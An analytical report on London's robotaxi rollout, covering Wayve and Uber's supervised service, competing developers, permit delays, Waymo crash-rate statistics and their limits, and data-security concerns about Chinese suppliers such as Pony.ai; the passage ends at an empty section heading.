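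In June, the BBC's *London's driverless revolution* described a car overtaking a bus while leaving enough room for an oncoming cyclist. It stopped for a pedestrian at one zebra crossing but accelerated over another while people were "dithering" beside it, which the correspondent called decisive. Drivers must give way once somebody has stepped onto a zebra crossing, and the Highway Code advises them to give way to people waiting to cross. If those pedestrians wanted to cross, a driving examiner might have faulted the car for not giving way.

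Two days before the launch, a reporter rode past Westminster Abbey and through construction zones while the driver kept his hands in his lap, according to The Irish Times. But Popa cites a Bloomberg journalist who rode that week and described the driver's hands hovering over the wheel. A driver whose hands are already near the wheel is more likely to take over early.

A driver took control for a few seconds during the first ride a British journalist made as a customer. The car had handled roadworks and traffic near a demonstration, and had responded correctly when a cyclist waved it forward at a mini roundabout, according to Arise TV's *Uber, Wayve Launch London's First Robotaxi Service*. Then, in a narrow side street, a parked van's back doors seemed to open. The car braked sharply, an alarm sounded and the driver took over.

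Wayve later said the driver had chosen to intervene and that the system would have handled the situation. That is possible, especially since the car had already braked. Wayve's claim would be harder to believe if the alarm was a request for the driver to take over. Neither Arise TV nor Eastern Eye's *Uber's robotaxis cost the same as a normal ride*, which describes the same ride, explains what the alarm meant.

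Phil Farrelly, a black-cab driver, described a worse failure to The Irish Times. He said that in mid-August two autonomous vehicles met on a one-lane road near Tower Bridge and blocked traffic until their safety drivers took over. This is a single account from someone with an interest in the technology failing, and he didn't say which company's cars they were. Such standoffs could become more common with more robotaxis on the road, because two cars programmed to give way may each wait a long time for the other to go first.

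These rides show that Wayve's cars can handle a good deal of ordinary London traffic, but there were too few of them to show much about how often the cars fail. If a driver had to take over on one trip in 50, which would be far too often for a driverless service, five journalists taking one ride each would still have a 90% chance of seeing no takeovers. Likewise, one takeover in a handful of rides does not mean that takeovers are common.

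The companies' own records could be much more useful. At three trips per car per day, roughly the rate in Zagreb, 15 cars would complete more than 16,000 rides in a year. In the University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*, Khastgir said the immediate value of this stage was the safety evidence it could generate. Uber did not promise in its launch statement to publish how often drivers take over. TfL says it will monitor the cars closely, so it may see more than the public does.

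### Waymo's and Baidu's tests

Waymo is testing far more cars in London than Uber and Wayve have in service. Its test fleet had about 100, according to *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*, published before TfL approved Wayve's cars. Waymo has spent months mapping the city with staff on board, and said in April 2026 that it was setting up several service centres there. It intends to launch without a person behind the wheel, so it can't use the private hire route that Uber and Wayve used and needs a permit for driverless rides before it can carry the public.

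Waymo announced a London launch for 2026. Wright reported that it still hadn't applied for the permit by mid-October, so it has almost certainly missed that date.

Baidu began road tests with safety operators in Brent, north-west London, on 28 July. Baidu and its partner Freenow, which belongs to Uber's rival Lyft, hope to carry the public from 2027, subject to approval, according to Telecompaper's *Baidu, Lyft start testing autonomous ride-hailing platform in London*. Baidu's RT6, a car designed as a robotaxi, appeared at a London demonstration on 22 October. The companies want to run cars without drivers on board during 2027 but have not confirmed a launch date, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026).

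Baidu's work with Uber is less clear. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Baidu was working with Uber and Lyft on the London pilot. The headline of TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) also links both companies to the Brent tests. But *Lyft and Baidu start testing robotaxis in London* (Dent, 2026) names only Lyft and Freenow, as does Telecompaper. Uber may therefore not be involved in these tests, though Baidu could still become the third supplier on Uber's London app.

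| Developer and partner | Stage reached in London | Cars reported | Target for driverless rides |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Wayve and Uber | Supervised rides since September 2026 | 12 to 15 | No date |
| Waymo | Testing without passengers | About 100 | 2026, almost certainly missed |
| Baidu and Lyft | Testing without passengers | Not reported | 2027 |
| Pony.ai and Uber | Testing announced, start not confirmed | Not reported | No date |

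### Why driverless rides are late

The official dates for driverless cars in Britain have moved both earlier and later. The previous government expected the cars by 2026. In May 2025 its successor delayed this to the second half of 2027, although Uber said it was "ready to go", according to the BBC's *UK driverless cars coming in 2027*. A month later ministers brought a pilot scheme forward to 2026, and Uber said it would launch in London that year, at first with a person in the driver's seat, according to Fortune (2025). Driverless services were then due by spring 2026, but that deadline was later moved to the end of the year. Analysts cited by The Irish Times now expect wider approval in 2027 or even 2028.

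The permit process is enough to explain why the companies missed the spring date. The government didn't accept applications until 15 May. Even if the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) had asked for TfL's consent that day, TfL's six weeks would have run until 25 June. The cars also needed several other approvals, so even a company whose cars drove well couldn't realistically have finished the process by the end of spring.

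The process is a weaker explanation for the months since then, because companies could have applied and apparently didn't. Some in the industry blame the lack of guidance from TfL, and *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (Sandle, 2026) also lists delays at TfL among the remaining barriers. Christina Calderato, TfL's strategy director, said TfL was "not holding up any decision". Both could be right, since companies may be waiting for the guidance before they apply.

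Popa reported in September that no operator had completed even the first stage of London's permit process. Immature technology could explain why nobody had got further with the parts that TfL doesn't control. The van-door intervention and the reported stand-off near Tower Bridge are some evidence that the cars still need help. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, has acknowledged "really hard problems to solve", and told CBS News that London has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco. Kaity Fischer of Wayve told the BBC that the company's "fully developed technology" won't need drivers, which implies that the present version isn't finished. However, she also described supervision as a way of working with local authorities.

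The technology explanation fits Waymo less well because Waymo already runs driverless services in 14 American cities, according to The Next Web. It still has to prove that its cars can drive safely in London, and the results of its tests there aren't public.

The evidence of disagreement within TfL and City Hall is weaker. Kersley's sources at TfL may well know what happened, but outsiders can't easily check their claims of infighting. The public evidence of a dispute between TfL and the national government is better. In March 2026, only weeks before driverless services were supposed to start, TfL's commissioner, Andy Lord, told the London Assembly that the Department for Transport might end up with more control over autonomous vehicles than TfL. He also said he knew of no commercial trial involving TfL. Ministers therefore seem to have set the start date without agreeing a firm plan with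 TfL.

London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, told the BBC he was concerned about jobs, congestion, accessibility and air quality. Shihao Fu, an analyst at the research firm IDTechEx, said politics could slow deployment "even if the technology is ready". TfL still approved Wayve's supervised cars in August, about two months after a drivers' union demanded a halt.

The publication of TfL's guidance should help to distinguish between these explanations. If several companies apply within a few weeks, the lack of guidance was probably holding them back, but if they wait another year, their cars or safety cases probably weren't ready.

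### What Pony.ai gains and loses by coming later

Pony.ai would benefit from some of the work that Uber and Wayve have already done. TfL has licensed a car with added self-driving equipment, and Uber's app can offer passengers a robotaxi and let them unlock it. Pony.ai can also see what TfL does when Wayve's one-year trial ends, which is due in the second half of 2027. If Waymo or Wayve applies for a driverless permit first, Pony.ai may learn from the outcome what TfL and DVSA want.

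Pony.ai has much less evidence from London than Wayve. Uber says Wayve has trained its system on the city's roads since 2018, and Wayve will soon have a year of passenger trips to use in a safety case. Pony.ai can cite many more driverless kilometres in China, but Khastgir warned against assuming that technology tested elsewhere is ready for London. Arriving late also increases the risk that TfL will decide there are enough robotaxis before Pony.ai applies.

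Uber hasn't said how it would divide trips between Wayve's and Pony.ai's cars. The simplest method would be to send the nearest suitable car, since passengers who wait too long may cancel. Pony.ai's cars would probably start in a small mapped area, which would limit their trips. They might specialise in airport trips, which Wayve's cars don't yet offer and Pony.ai already provides in Zagreb and Shenzhen. But whatever keeps Wayve's cars from serving London's airports may also apply to Pony.ai's.

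Uber has a reason to favour Wayve cars because it owns them. Suppose a passenger requests a £12 trip, and a Wayve car and a Pony.ai car are equally close. If a fleet partner owns the Pony.ai car and Uber takes its usual cut, which eWeek's *Uber's London Robotaxi Waitlist Signals a Bigger Autonomous Ride-Hailing Push* puts at about 25%, Uber gets about £3. Uber has to pay for the Wayve car and its driver whether or not the car carries anyone, so if Wayve also takes 25%, Uber keeps £9, less a little for charging and cleaning. The actual split between Uber and Wayve is not public, but Uber would prefer its own car unless Wayve's share was very large.

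A fleet partner should therefore be wary of buying cars for London unless Uber guarantees it a minimum income or number of trips. Uber might agree in order to keep a second supplier, particularly if it doubted that Wayve could soon take the drivers out of its cars.

At first there would probably be enough passengers for both Pony.ai and Wayve. With 15 cars each, they would make up a tiny fraction of Uber's London fleet and compete mainly with human drivers. If each had hundreds of cars, it would matter more which company removed its safety drivers first. In the illustrative costs used earlier, a supervised car costs £420 a day to run and a driverless one £100. If Wayve got its permit a year before Pony.ai, Uber could lower the price of Wayve rides, and a fleet partner still paying Pony.ai's safety drivers would struggle to match that price.

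## What crash statistics can say about London

No company has yet carried the public through London without a driver, so there are no London crash statistics for driverless cars. Most of the useful figures come from the United States and concern Waymo. They are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do where Waymo operates, but much weaker evidence of how safe Pony.ai's cars would be in London.

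### How to compare a robotaxi with human drivers

A fleet that drives twice as far will probably have about twice as many crashes, so researchers divide crashes by distance, usually in millions of miles. To judge the result, they also need the crash rate of human drivers on similar roads. A robotaxi that works mainly in a city centre meets more pedestrians and junctions than the average car, so comparing it with suburban drivers would make it look worse than it is.

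Unreported crashes are harder to account for. American robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while human drivers often drive away without reporting them. Waymo cites an official estimate that police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes, and the proportion is much higher for crashes that only damage property. Researchers can add an estimate of the missing crashes to the human total, compare only severe crashes, which people usually report, or exclude robotaxi incidents that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported to the police.

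A robotaxi company counts its own crashed cars, so the human figure it is compared with has to count crashed cars too, rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Crashes in American police reports involve an average of 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

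### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company publishes these rates:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
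| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Over the full distance, that is about 182 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with the 1,023 expected for average human drivers. Waymo's count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault and injuries to people outside its cars. The biggest improvement was at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. Rear-end crashes were only 48% below the expected number, and they make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

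Waymo builds the human benchmark from police records and traffic data for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Even without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

The serious-injury figure is less certain. It is based on only about three Waymo crashes, and the company marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Its benchmark is the average driver, including drunk and distracted ones, whereas British law requires a system to be as safe as a competent and careful driver. Waymo has a model of an attentive driver for simulations, but nobody knows how many miles such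 people drive, so it can't calculate a crash rate for them.

Researchers can check much of this work because Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies each crash in the federal database. The result has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of the types of crashes that driverless cars have, reports that an earlier analysis of just 7.1 million Waymo miles found an 80% reduction in injury crashes.

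### Independent checks on the result

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 977 incidents that companies had reported to the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing those that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or involved manual driving, they read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported 78% of them to the police.

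That left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis. In two-car crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the car in front twice, while other drivers ran into them 13 times.

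The study isn't completely independent of Waymo, which provided the mileage and quotes the institute's chief research officer on its website under a heading about research partners. But the institute's researchers classified the crashes themselves, using a method that doesn't require estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report. The institute's president, David Harkey, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

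In San Francisco, Waymo's measured safety advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put the figure at 1.27. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes explains some of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives extra weight to the crowded districts where its cars work, while the IIHS researchers used the whole built-up area. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% lower than that of human drivers by its own figures and 76% lower by the IIHS figures. When the IIHS researchers included crashes without injuries, the reduction was only 35%. Waymo's weighting seems fairer for a service concentrated in a city centre. Anyone making this comparison for London would have to choose between the crash rate in a central district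 such as Soho and the rate for Greater London.

Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo also had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers overall, according to a study cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving the newest cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the gap. The reinsurer Swiss Re did this research with Waymo, so it checks the crash statistics by a different method but is not fully independent.

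Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. This can explain part of the fall in injuries, but not the similar fall in crashes that set off airbags, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

The results for cyclists are the least certain for London. The IIHS study found only three collisions with cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo's rate was 62% lower than human drivers' or nearly four times as high. Waymo's longer record is more encouraging, with nine cyclist injury crashes compared with an expected 65.

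### Why Waymo's record doesn't belong to Pony.ai

Pony.ai's results, annual report and service announcements don't allow the same comparison for its 40 million driverless kilometres (about 25 million miles), because they give neither a full count of crashes nor a human crash rate for the same streets. Its 2025 claim to be ten times safer than a human driver has the same weakness, although the sample may have been large enough. The claim was based on 500,000 hours, which would be about 7.5 million miles at an average of 15 mph, slightly more than in the early Waymo analysis.

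Even a list of crashes without the mileage would help a little. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types to see, for example, whether a smaller share of driverless crashes happen at junctions. This can reveal weaknesses in a system, but a company could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash too often.

Waymo's results are not a reliable substitute for Pony.ai's, even though both companies use similar kinds of sensors and detailed maps, because how often a robotaxi fails to detect a pedestrian depends on the particular system. Some advantages are common to all robotaxis. Mr Brennan, a transport adviser who raised several concerns about driverless taxis in Westminster, still considered them likely to be safer because they don't drink, take drugs or look at their phones, according to Highways News' *Transport adviser issues driverless taxi safety warning*.

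Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, is a good reason for caution. In 2023 it was running driverless cars in San Francisco, as Waymo was, but it stopped that October after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that people would probably or possibly have reported to the police. They couldn't calculate a rate because only Waymo had published suitable mileage. They warn that their findings may not apply to other companies, or even to Waymo's future locations.

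### From San Francisco to London

The London Assembly's Transport Committee wrote in October that it remained "unconvinced" that the American results would apply to London's complex roads. It had heard that hesitant cars and unexpected manoeuvres were creating risks. One of its witnesses, Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, questioned the companies' safety claims.

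Waymo has a process for deciding when its software is ready. It has tested this process against its crash record, and argues that it should produce similar results in new places. Wright reported that Waymo also said, in a document called "Vision for London", that it was ready to work with the city to earn its consent. The trade association techUK, whose members include companies preparing to launch in London, told the committee that Britain's rules would be the most comprehensive and secure in the world once complete. That claim is about the safeguards and isn't evidence of how the cars will drive.

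The National (2026) called London's streets slow, narrow, winding and full of roadworks. David Wong of the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders told the newspaper not to underestimate the cars. He had ridden in a Waymo through hilly San Francisco during a chaotic rush hour. One good ride is little evidence of safety, but San Francisco is at least a better guide to London than Phoenix is.

Waymo's figures for individual cities are the best argument that its results will transfer. Its benchmark for human drivers varies from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while its own rate varies only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. So its cars seem to cope with busier cities better than human drivers do. However, all five places have American roads, driving on the right and hardly any snow. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that the cars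 use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand.

The American and British figures can't be compared fairly. Britain records about 0.37 casualties per million vehicle miles, so Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes would make its cars seem almost twice as dangerous as British drivers. The same comparison for serious injuries and deaths would make Waymo seem about eight times safer. But the British figures count injured people, not crashed cars, and cover motorways and country roads as well as city streets. Waymo's figures include alleged minor injuries, many of which a British driver would never report to the police. The two countries also define serious injuries differently.

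A percentage reduction in crashes measured in America can't be assumed to apply in London, because it depends on how well local people drive. If human drivers in London had half as many injury crashes per mile as the human drivers in Waymo's American benchmark, and Waymo's own rate stayed the same, its 82% reduction would become 64%.

On this evidence, Waymo could probably drive more safely than the average London driver once its software has been adequately adapted to the city. The same conclusion about Pony.ai would be a guess until the company publishes its crash data.

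### How many miles London would need

Robotaxis driving in London could provide local evidence, but a small fleet would take a very long time to do so. If robotaxis injure people at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of no injuries in *n* miles is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is 3. So if nobody is injured in *n* miles, the 95% upper limit on the injury rate is about 3/*n* per mile.

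The transport research company TRL (2026) gives the final casualty figures for Great Britain in 2025: 1,538 people killed, 29,918 killed or seriously injured, and 127,883 casualties in all. The death rate in the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, provisional estimates* for the year to June 2025 implies traffic of about 343 billion vehicle miles a year. Dividing the casualty figures by this traffic estimate gives the rates in the table below.

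If the 15 cars that Transport for London (TfL) has approved for Uber and Wayve drove as much as Waymo's cars in America, they would cover about 1 million miles a year. Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, and the London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London* puts Waymo's fleet at over 3,000 cars, which works out to about 1,300 miles per car per week. London's traffic would probably make the total lower.

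| Outcome | British rate per billion miles | Miles needed with no such casualty | Time for 15 cars | Time for 500 cars |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any injury or death | 373 | 8 million | 8 years | 3 months |
| Serious injury or death | 87 | 34 million | 34 years | 1 year |
| Death | 4.5 | 670 million | 670 years | 20 years |

After one year without an injury, the upper limit on the 15 cars' injury rate would be 3 per million miles, about eight times the national rate. Fifteen cars with average human drivers would also have roughly a 70% chance of a year without an injury. If the fleet did injure somebody, the 3 in the formula would rise to about 4.7, and the cars would need to drive almost 13 million miles to show that they were no worse than average.

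These are rough estimates. Central London probably has more injuries per mile than the country as a whole, which would shorten the first wait. If its rate were three times as high, the cars would need fewer than 3 million miles. Police also miss some injuries, and in its *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* the Department for Transport couldn't tell whether the fall in casualties was real or partly due to changes in reporting. The formula assumes constant risk, but a company would update its software many times in eight years. The calculation applies only to driverless cars, because in Uber and Wayve's present service a year without injuries would partly reflect the safety drivers' skill.

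Even Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to judge its effect on deaths. Its 271 million miles are about 40% of the distance in the table. Regulators will have to decide about a London service long before anyone can measure its death rate there, so they will have to rely on simulations, near misses and less serious crashes.

Single crashes attract far more attention than these rates do. On 27 June 2026 a Waymo car turning right off the Old Kent Road collided with an oncoming motorbike. O'Malley (2026) wrote in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain…* that many people treated a photograph of the scene as proof that the cars were dangerous. A photograph can't show how far the fleet had driven without a crash, or how often human drivers make the same mistake.

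### What crash rates miss

A robotaxi can do serious harm without hitting anything. In March 2026 a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), a web copy of a report by The Verge. Such delays rarely appear in the federal crash data. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the car, both for its own cars and for the human benchmark. So if a motorcyclist swerved round a stopped robotaxi and hit a van, the crash wouldn't count against Waymo.

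Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, says Tumlin's evidence to the committee included problems of this kind, such as overcautious cars stuck in the road and numerous difficulties with emergency vehicles. Wolmar has long opposed driverless cars, but the committee also reported "disjointed interactions with emergency services". He says there has already been an incident with ambulances in London, and that he cycled past a test car stuck in a one-way street because it couldn't determine whether a parking car was in its way.

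San Francisco's difficulties have continued since Tumlin's time. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had promoted the city's technology companies, backed a bill in Congress to regulate robotaxis more tightly after a series of Waymo breakdowns disrupted traffic, according to E&E News' *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*. Waymo replied that it shared the city's goals and would keep working with city agencies, EVwire reported.

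Injury rates leave out traffic violations that endanger children or cyclists without hurting them. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported that Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta illegally passed stopped school buses, and kept doing so after a software update meant to stop it. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars often pull into cycle lanes to pick up passengers.

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 after a failure of this kind. Several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars holding back traffic, Fortune reported that month. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. The 82% figure covers only ordinary streets, so the incident doesn't contradict it. But a car that misjudges a closure on a freeway might do the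 same at a burst water main in Camden, where firefighters could be standing in the road.

The Transport Committee wants TfL to require operators to share comprehensive data and work more closely with the emergency services, according to Wright. Records of blocked roads and delayed emergency vehicles would be especially useful. Even 15 cars could produce meaningful figures on stoppages within a year, because stoppages are likely to be much more common than injuries.

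## Chinese technology, data and national security

Several British politicians worry that the Chinese government could exploit robotaxis' cameras and the developer's ability to change the cars' software remotely. Their concern combines four claims: the cars record streets and people, somebody in China could reach the data or the software, an attacker could stop or misdirect a whole fleet, and Britain could come to depend on a foreign supplier. The first claim is a fact, but the other three are mostly inferences from what the technology and Chinese law would allow. Much of the British debate has been about Baidu rather than Pony.ai.

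### What the cars record

A Gen-7 car can't drive without its sensors, so its cameras film pedestrians, including people who don't use Uber. Under Britain's pilot scheme for driverless cars, the Department for Transport also expects the driving system to record data on its own safety performance and the operator to monitor the passenger compartment by CCTV or similar means.

A larger fleet would capture more of the city. London has roughly 9,000 miles of road. If 15 robotaxis each drove as far as Waymo's cars do in America, they would pass an average spot about once every three days. A fleet of 500 would pass it about ten times a day, and would pass spots on busy central streets far more often. In *A thousand Chinese Robotaxis could lock down London*, Syrytczyk, who works for a new think tank called the Institute for Driverless Transport, suggests that robotaxis could follow a particular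 person or watch who goes in and out of a building, but cites no case of this happening.

Experts who spoke to the London Assembly raised the security implications of Chinese-made cars collecting data on the city's streets, according to GB News' *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse*. Records of who travelled where are more sensitive than the layout of the streets, which anyone can photograph or find on a map. In The House's *Who's Behind The Wheel Of Self-Driving Taxis?* (2026), the Labour MP Alex Sobel said he fears the Chinese state could use passengers' personal information against Hong Kongers, Tibetans, Uyghurs and Chinese dissidents in Britain. Someone with a log of trips to an activist's address could identify some of the activist's friends.

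### Who could reach the data

Under a law that China passed in 2017, its companies and citizens have to help the country's intelligence services, as Syrytczyk points out. Beijing could therefore demand data from Pony.ai, but the law is not evidence that it has done so.

Pony.ai has a routine reason to move data between countries. Engineers retraining its software would want recordings of difficult situations in London, such as two drivers negotiating a narrow street, and some of those engineers are likely to be in China. Storing the recordings in Britain would offer limited protection, because an engineer in Guangzhou with the right password could still open them remotely.

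The closest technical finding to Pony.ai's case comes from Oslo, where a security check in late 2025 found that 300 electric buses made by the Chinese company Yutong were sending data to China, The House reported. Yutong said it needed the data to "optimise" the buses' performance, and Norway's transport authorities moved to block its access. The finding doesn't show what data Pony.ai's cars send.

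The make of car matters too, because a modern car often has its own data link to its manufacturer. The robotaxis in Zagreb are built by the Chinese carmaker BAIC and use Pony.ai's driving system, according to newmobility.news' *The robotaxi has arrived in Europe… if you live in Zagreb* (2026). Using a Toyota in London would avoid any data link to a Chinese carmaker, though Pony.ai's own connection would remain.

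### Stopping a fleet from a distance

The Oslo check also raised the possibility of a "kill switch", a way for the manufacturer to disable the buses remotely. Syrytczyk says the transport agency, Ruter, found a Romanian eSIM, a built-in mobile connection that could conceivably have cut a bus's power. Neither account mentions anyone using it to stop a bus. Britain has about 700 Yutong buses. Their importer says they pose no security risk, and nobody has reported finding a kill switch in them.

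There is better evidence that many robotaxis can stop at once. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Baidu's cars stopped suddenly in Wuhan, some of them in live traffic. Syrytczyk says this was "described as a cybersecurity incident", but that second-hand account doesn't establish whether an attacker was responsible. A faulty update can have the same effect as a hostile one when a whole fleet runs the same software.

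Pony.ai's remote assistants can't steer the cars, so they couldn't misuse their role to do so. But whoever controls the software updates could change how every car drives. The backup hardware in a Gen-7 car protects against a broken part, but would be less useful if a bad update reached both the main system and the backup.

The most speculative version of the concern is that robotaxis could be used as weapons. Alessandro Arduino of King's College London told The House that even a kill switch would worry him less than whether the operating companies could keep their data safe from malicious actors.

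The British government has published little to settle the matter. In February 2026 an MP asked what assessment the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had made of kill switches in Chinese cars and buses. The minister's written answer, *Cybersecurity* (Jarvis, 2026), referred to the NCSC's general guidance and two United Nations vehicle regulations but gave no specific finding, though a classified assessment may exist.

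### Depending on a foreign supplier

London doesn't depend on Pony.ai now, since the company has no service there and Uber could use Wayve and tens of thousands of human drivers instead. The claim about dependence is therefore a forecast about a much larger market. The London Assembly has noted that some experts are concerned about "proprietary lock-in", in which a city's transport comes to rely on technology that a private company controls.

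The fleet partner would depend on Pony.ai's technology long before London did. If it bought 500 cars fitted with Gen-7 and ministers then banned Pony.ai's software, it couldn't simply install Wayve's, which works with different sensors and without detailed maps. Britain's mobile operators faced a similar problem in 2020, when the government halted the use of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in 5G networks and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they had.

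Pony.ai's expansion fits Chinese government policy. In a plan published in September 2026, China's industry ministry and eight other agencies urged smart-vehicle companies to expand abroad, Gasgoo reported. Many governments promote exports, so the plan is weak evidence that the government is directing Pony.ai's choice of cities.

### What Pony.ai and Uber have promised

Pony.ai's clearest public statements on data and the Chinese state are about the United States. In May 2025 the heads of two congressional panels asked the US securities regulator to delist several Chinese companies, including Pony.ai, over alleged military ties. James Peng, Pony.ai's chief executive, told Edgecliffe-Johnson (*‘Mass deployment is just around the corner’*, 2025) that the company had never worked directly with the military, but that some of its partners probably had separate divisions that did. He also said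 that Pony.ai was "definitely not transferring data" between the United States and China.

That assurance doesn't cover Britain. In the interview *MOVE 2026 James Peng* (2026), Peng said that European regulators probably care more about data privacy and security than regulators elsewhere. Neither the published part of the interview nor Pony.ai's reported statements about London include a promise about where European data would stay. Baidu, by contrast, has promised to store its service data in Britain, according to Syrytczyk. In an account that Gasgoo published, Pony.ai lists "network defenses" against attacks that flood its servers with traffic.

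In a more general reply, an Uber spokesperson told The House that Uber works only with self-driving companies that meet "Uber's own high standards" and comply with the law on safety, security and privacy, whatever country they come from. The spokesperson didn't specify those standards or name anyone outside Uber who checks them.

The local fleet partner, which Pony.ai and Uber could cite as a safeguard, would not necessarily control the software in the cars it owns. Syrytczyk says it is unclear how much control Verne has over the Zagreb cars and how much access Pony.ai keeps. In Switzerland, the public transport operator PostAuto has a stricter arrangement with Baidu for a service due in 2027. PostAuto owns the cars and the data they collect, can take the cars apart to look for hidden connections, and must use remote operators who are based in Switzerland and have Swiss driving licences.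 This would be a good model for London, although taking a car apart would not help the operator check later software updates.

There is no public sign that an outside body has checked Pony.ai's or Uber's assurances for Britain, and announcing a plan doesn't trigger a check. When a member of the House of Lords asked in January 2026 whether the government had checked the safety of Lyft and Baidu, Hendy (2026), in *Driverless Vehicles*, replied that the permit scheme had not yet started and that no permits had been issued. A British authority would probably first examine Pony.ai's security in detail when the company applied to the pilot scheme.

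### What the pilot scheme demands

The operator of a driverless fleet must assess itself against the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework. The framework covers how an organisation manages security risks, protects itself from attacks, detects them and limits the damage. The operator supplies evidence for its assessment, and the authorities can ask for more, such as a diagram of how data flow between the car and the remote staff. That diagram could be especially useful in Pony.ai's case, because it ought to show any link to China.

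The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) also examines the car and its software updates under the two UN regulations that Jarvis cited, Regulation 155 on cyber security and Regulation 156 on software updates. The company must report some updates to the VCA in advance.

The operator has to assess the insider risk of every job in its control rooms, depots and customer-support centres. It should consider whether an employee could influence the driving, override a security system or watch video from the car. The department tells operators to consider criminal record checks for operational staff, and may set stricter requirements for high-risk remote roles. Control centres should have restricted entry, electronic logs, CCTV and plans for a power failure.

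The operator must notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning of a reportable cyber incident and send a fuller report within 30 days of learning of it. For the cars, the duty also covers suspected attacks and newly discovered weaknesses. For the operator's own systems, it covers suspected or confirmed attacks that have affected the organisation. If the company fails to report an incident, it can lose the special order that allows its cars on the road.

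### What the conditions would catch

| Event | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A hacker copies passenger records from the operator's server | The operator must report it within 72 hours of finding out |
| A remote assistant sells video of a passenger | Background checks may prevent it, and electronic logs may expose it |
| A planned update would make the cars easier to stop remotely | The VCA may examine it first, if the change requires notice |
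| The Chinese state orders Pony.ai to copy data that its staff can already open | British regulators might never find out |
| A test car with a safety driver films a street | The pilot conditions don't apply |

The conditions protect much better against hackers and dishonest employees than against a government that can give orders to the supplier. A state order involves no break-in, and the employee who carries it out may have a clean criminal record and permission to see the files. Copying the data could break British data protection law, which restricts transfers of personal data abroad, but the law could be enforced only if somebody noticed the copying. The Department for Transport doesn't assess suppliers by nationality or ownership. Operators must say where their remote staff work, but the guidance doesn't require those staff to be in Britain.

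The transport secretary still makes the final decision on each special order. Ministers could probably refuse Pony.ai on security grounds without imposing a general ban, though the company could challenge a refusal in court.

A bigger gap is that the scheme doesn't cover cars with safety drivers. Connick explained that these need no special permit for testing. Pony.ai could even carry paying passengers in London under minicab rules before anyone had assessed it against the NCSC's framework. Ordinary data protection law and the non-binding code of practice for testing would still apply. Local politicians have paid more attention to other problems, and the London Assembly Transport Committee's October report has no chapter on data security or cyber attacks.

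### The American, British and EU positions

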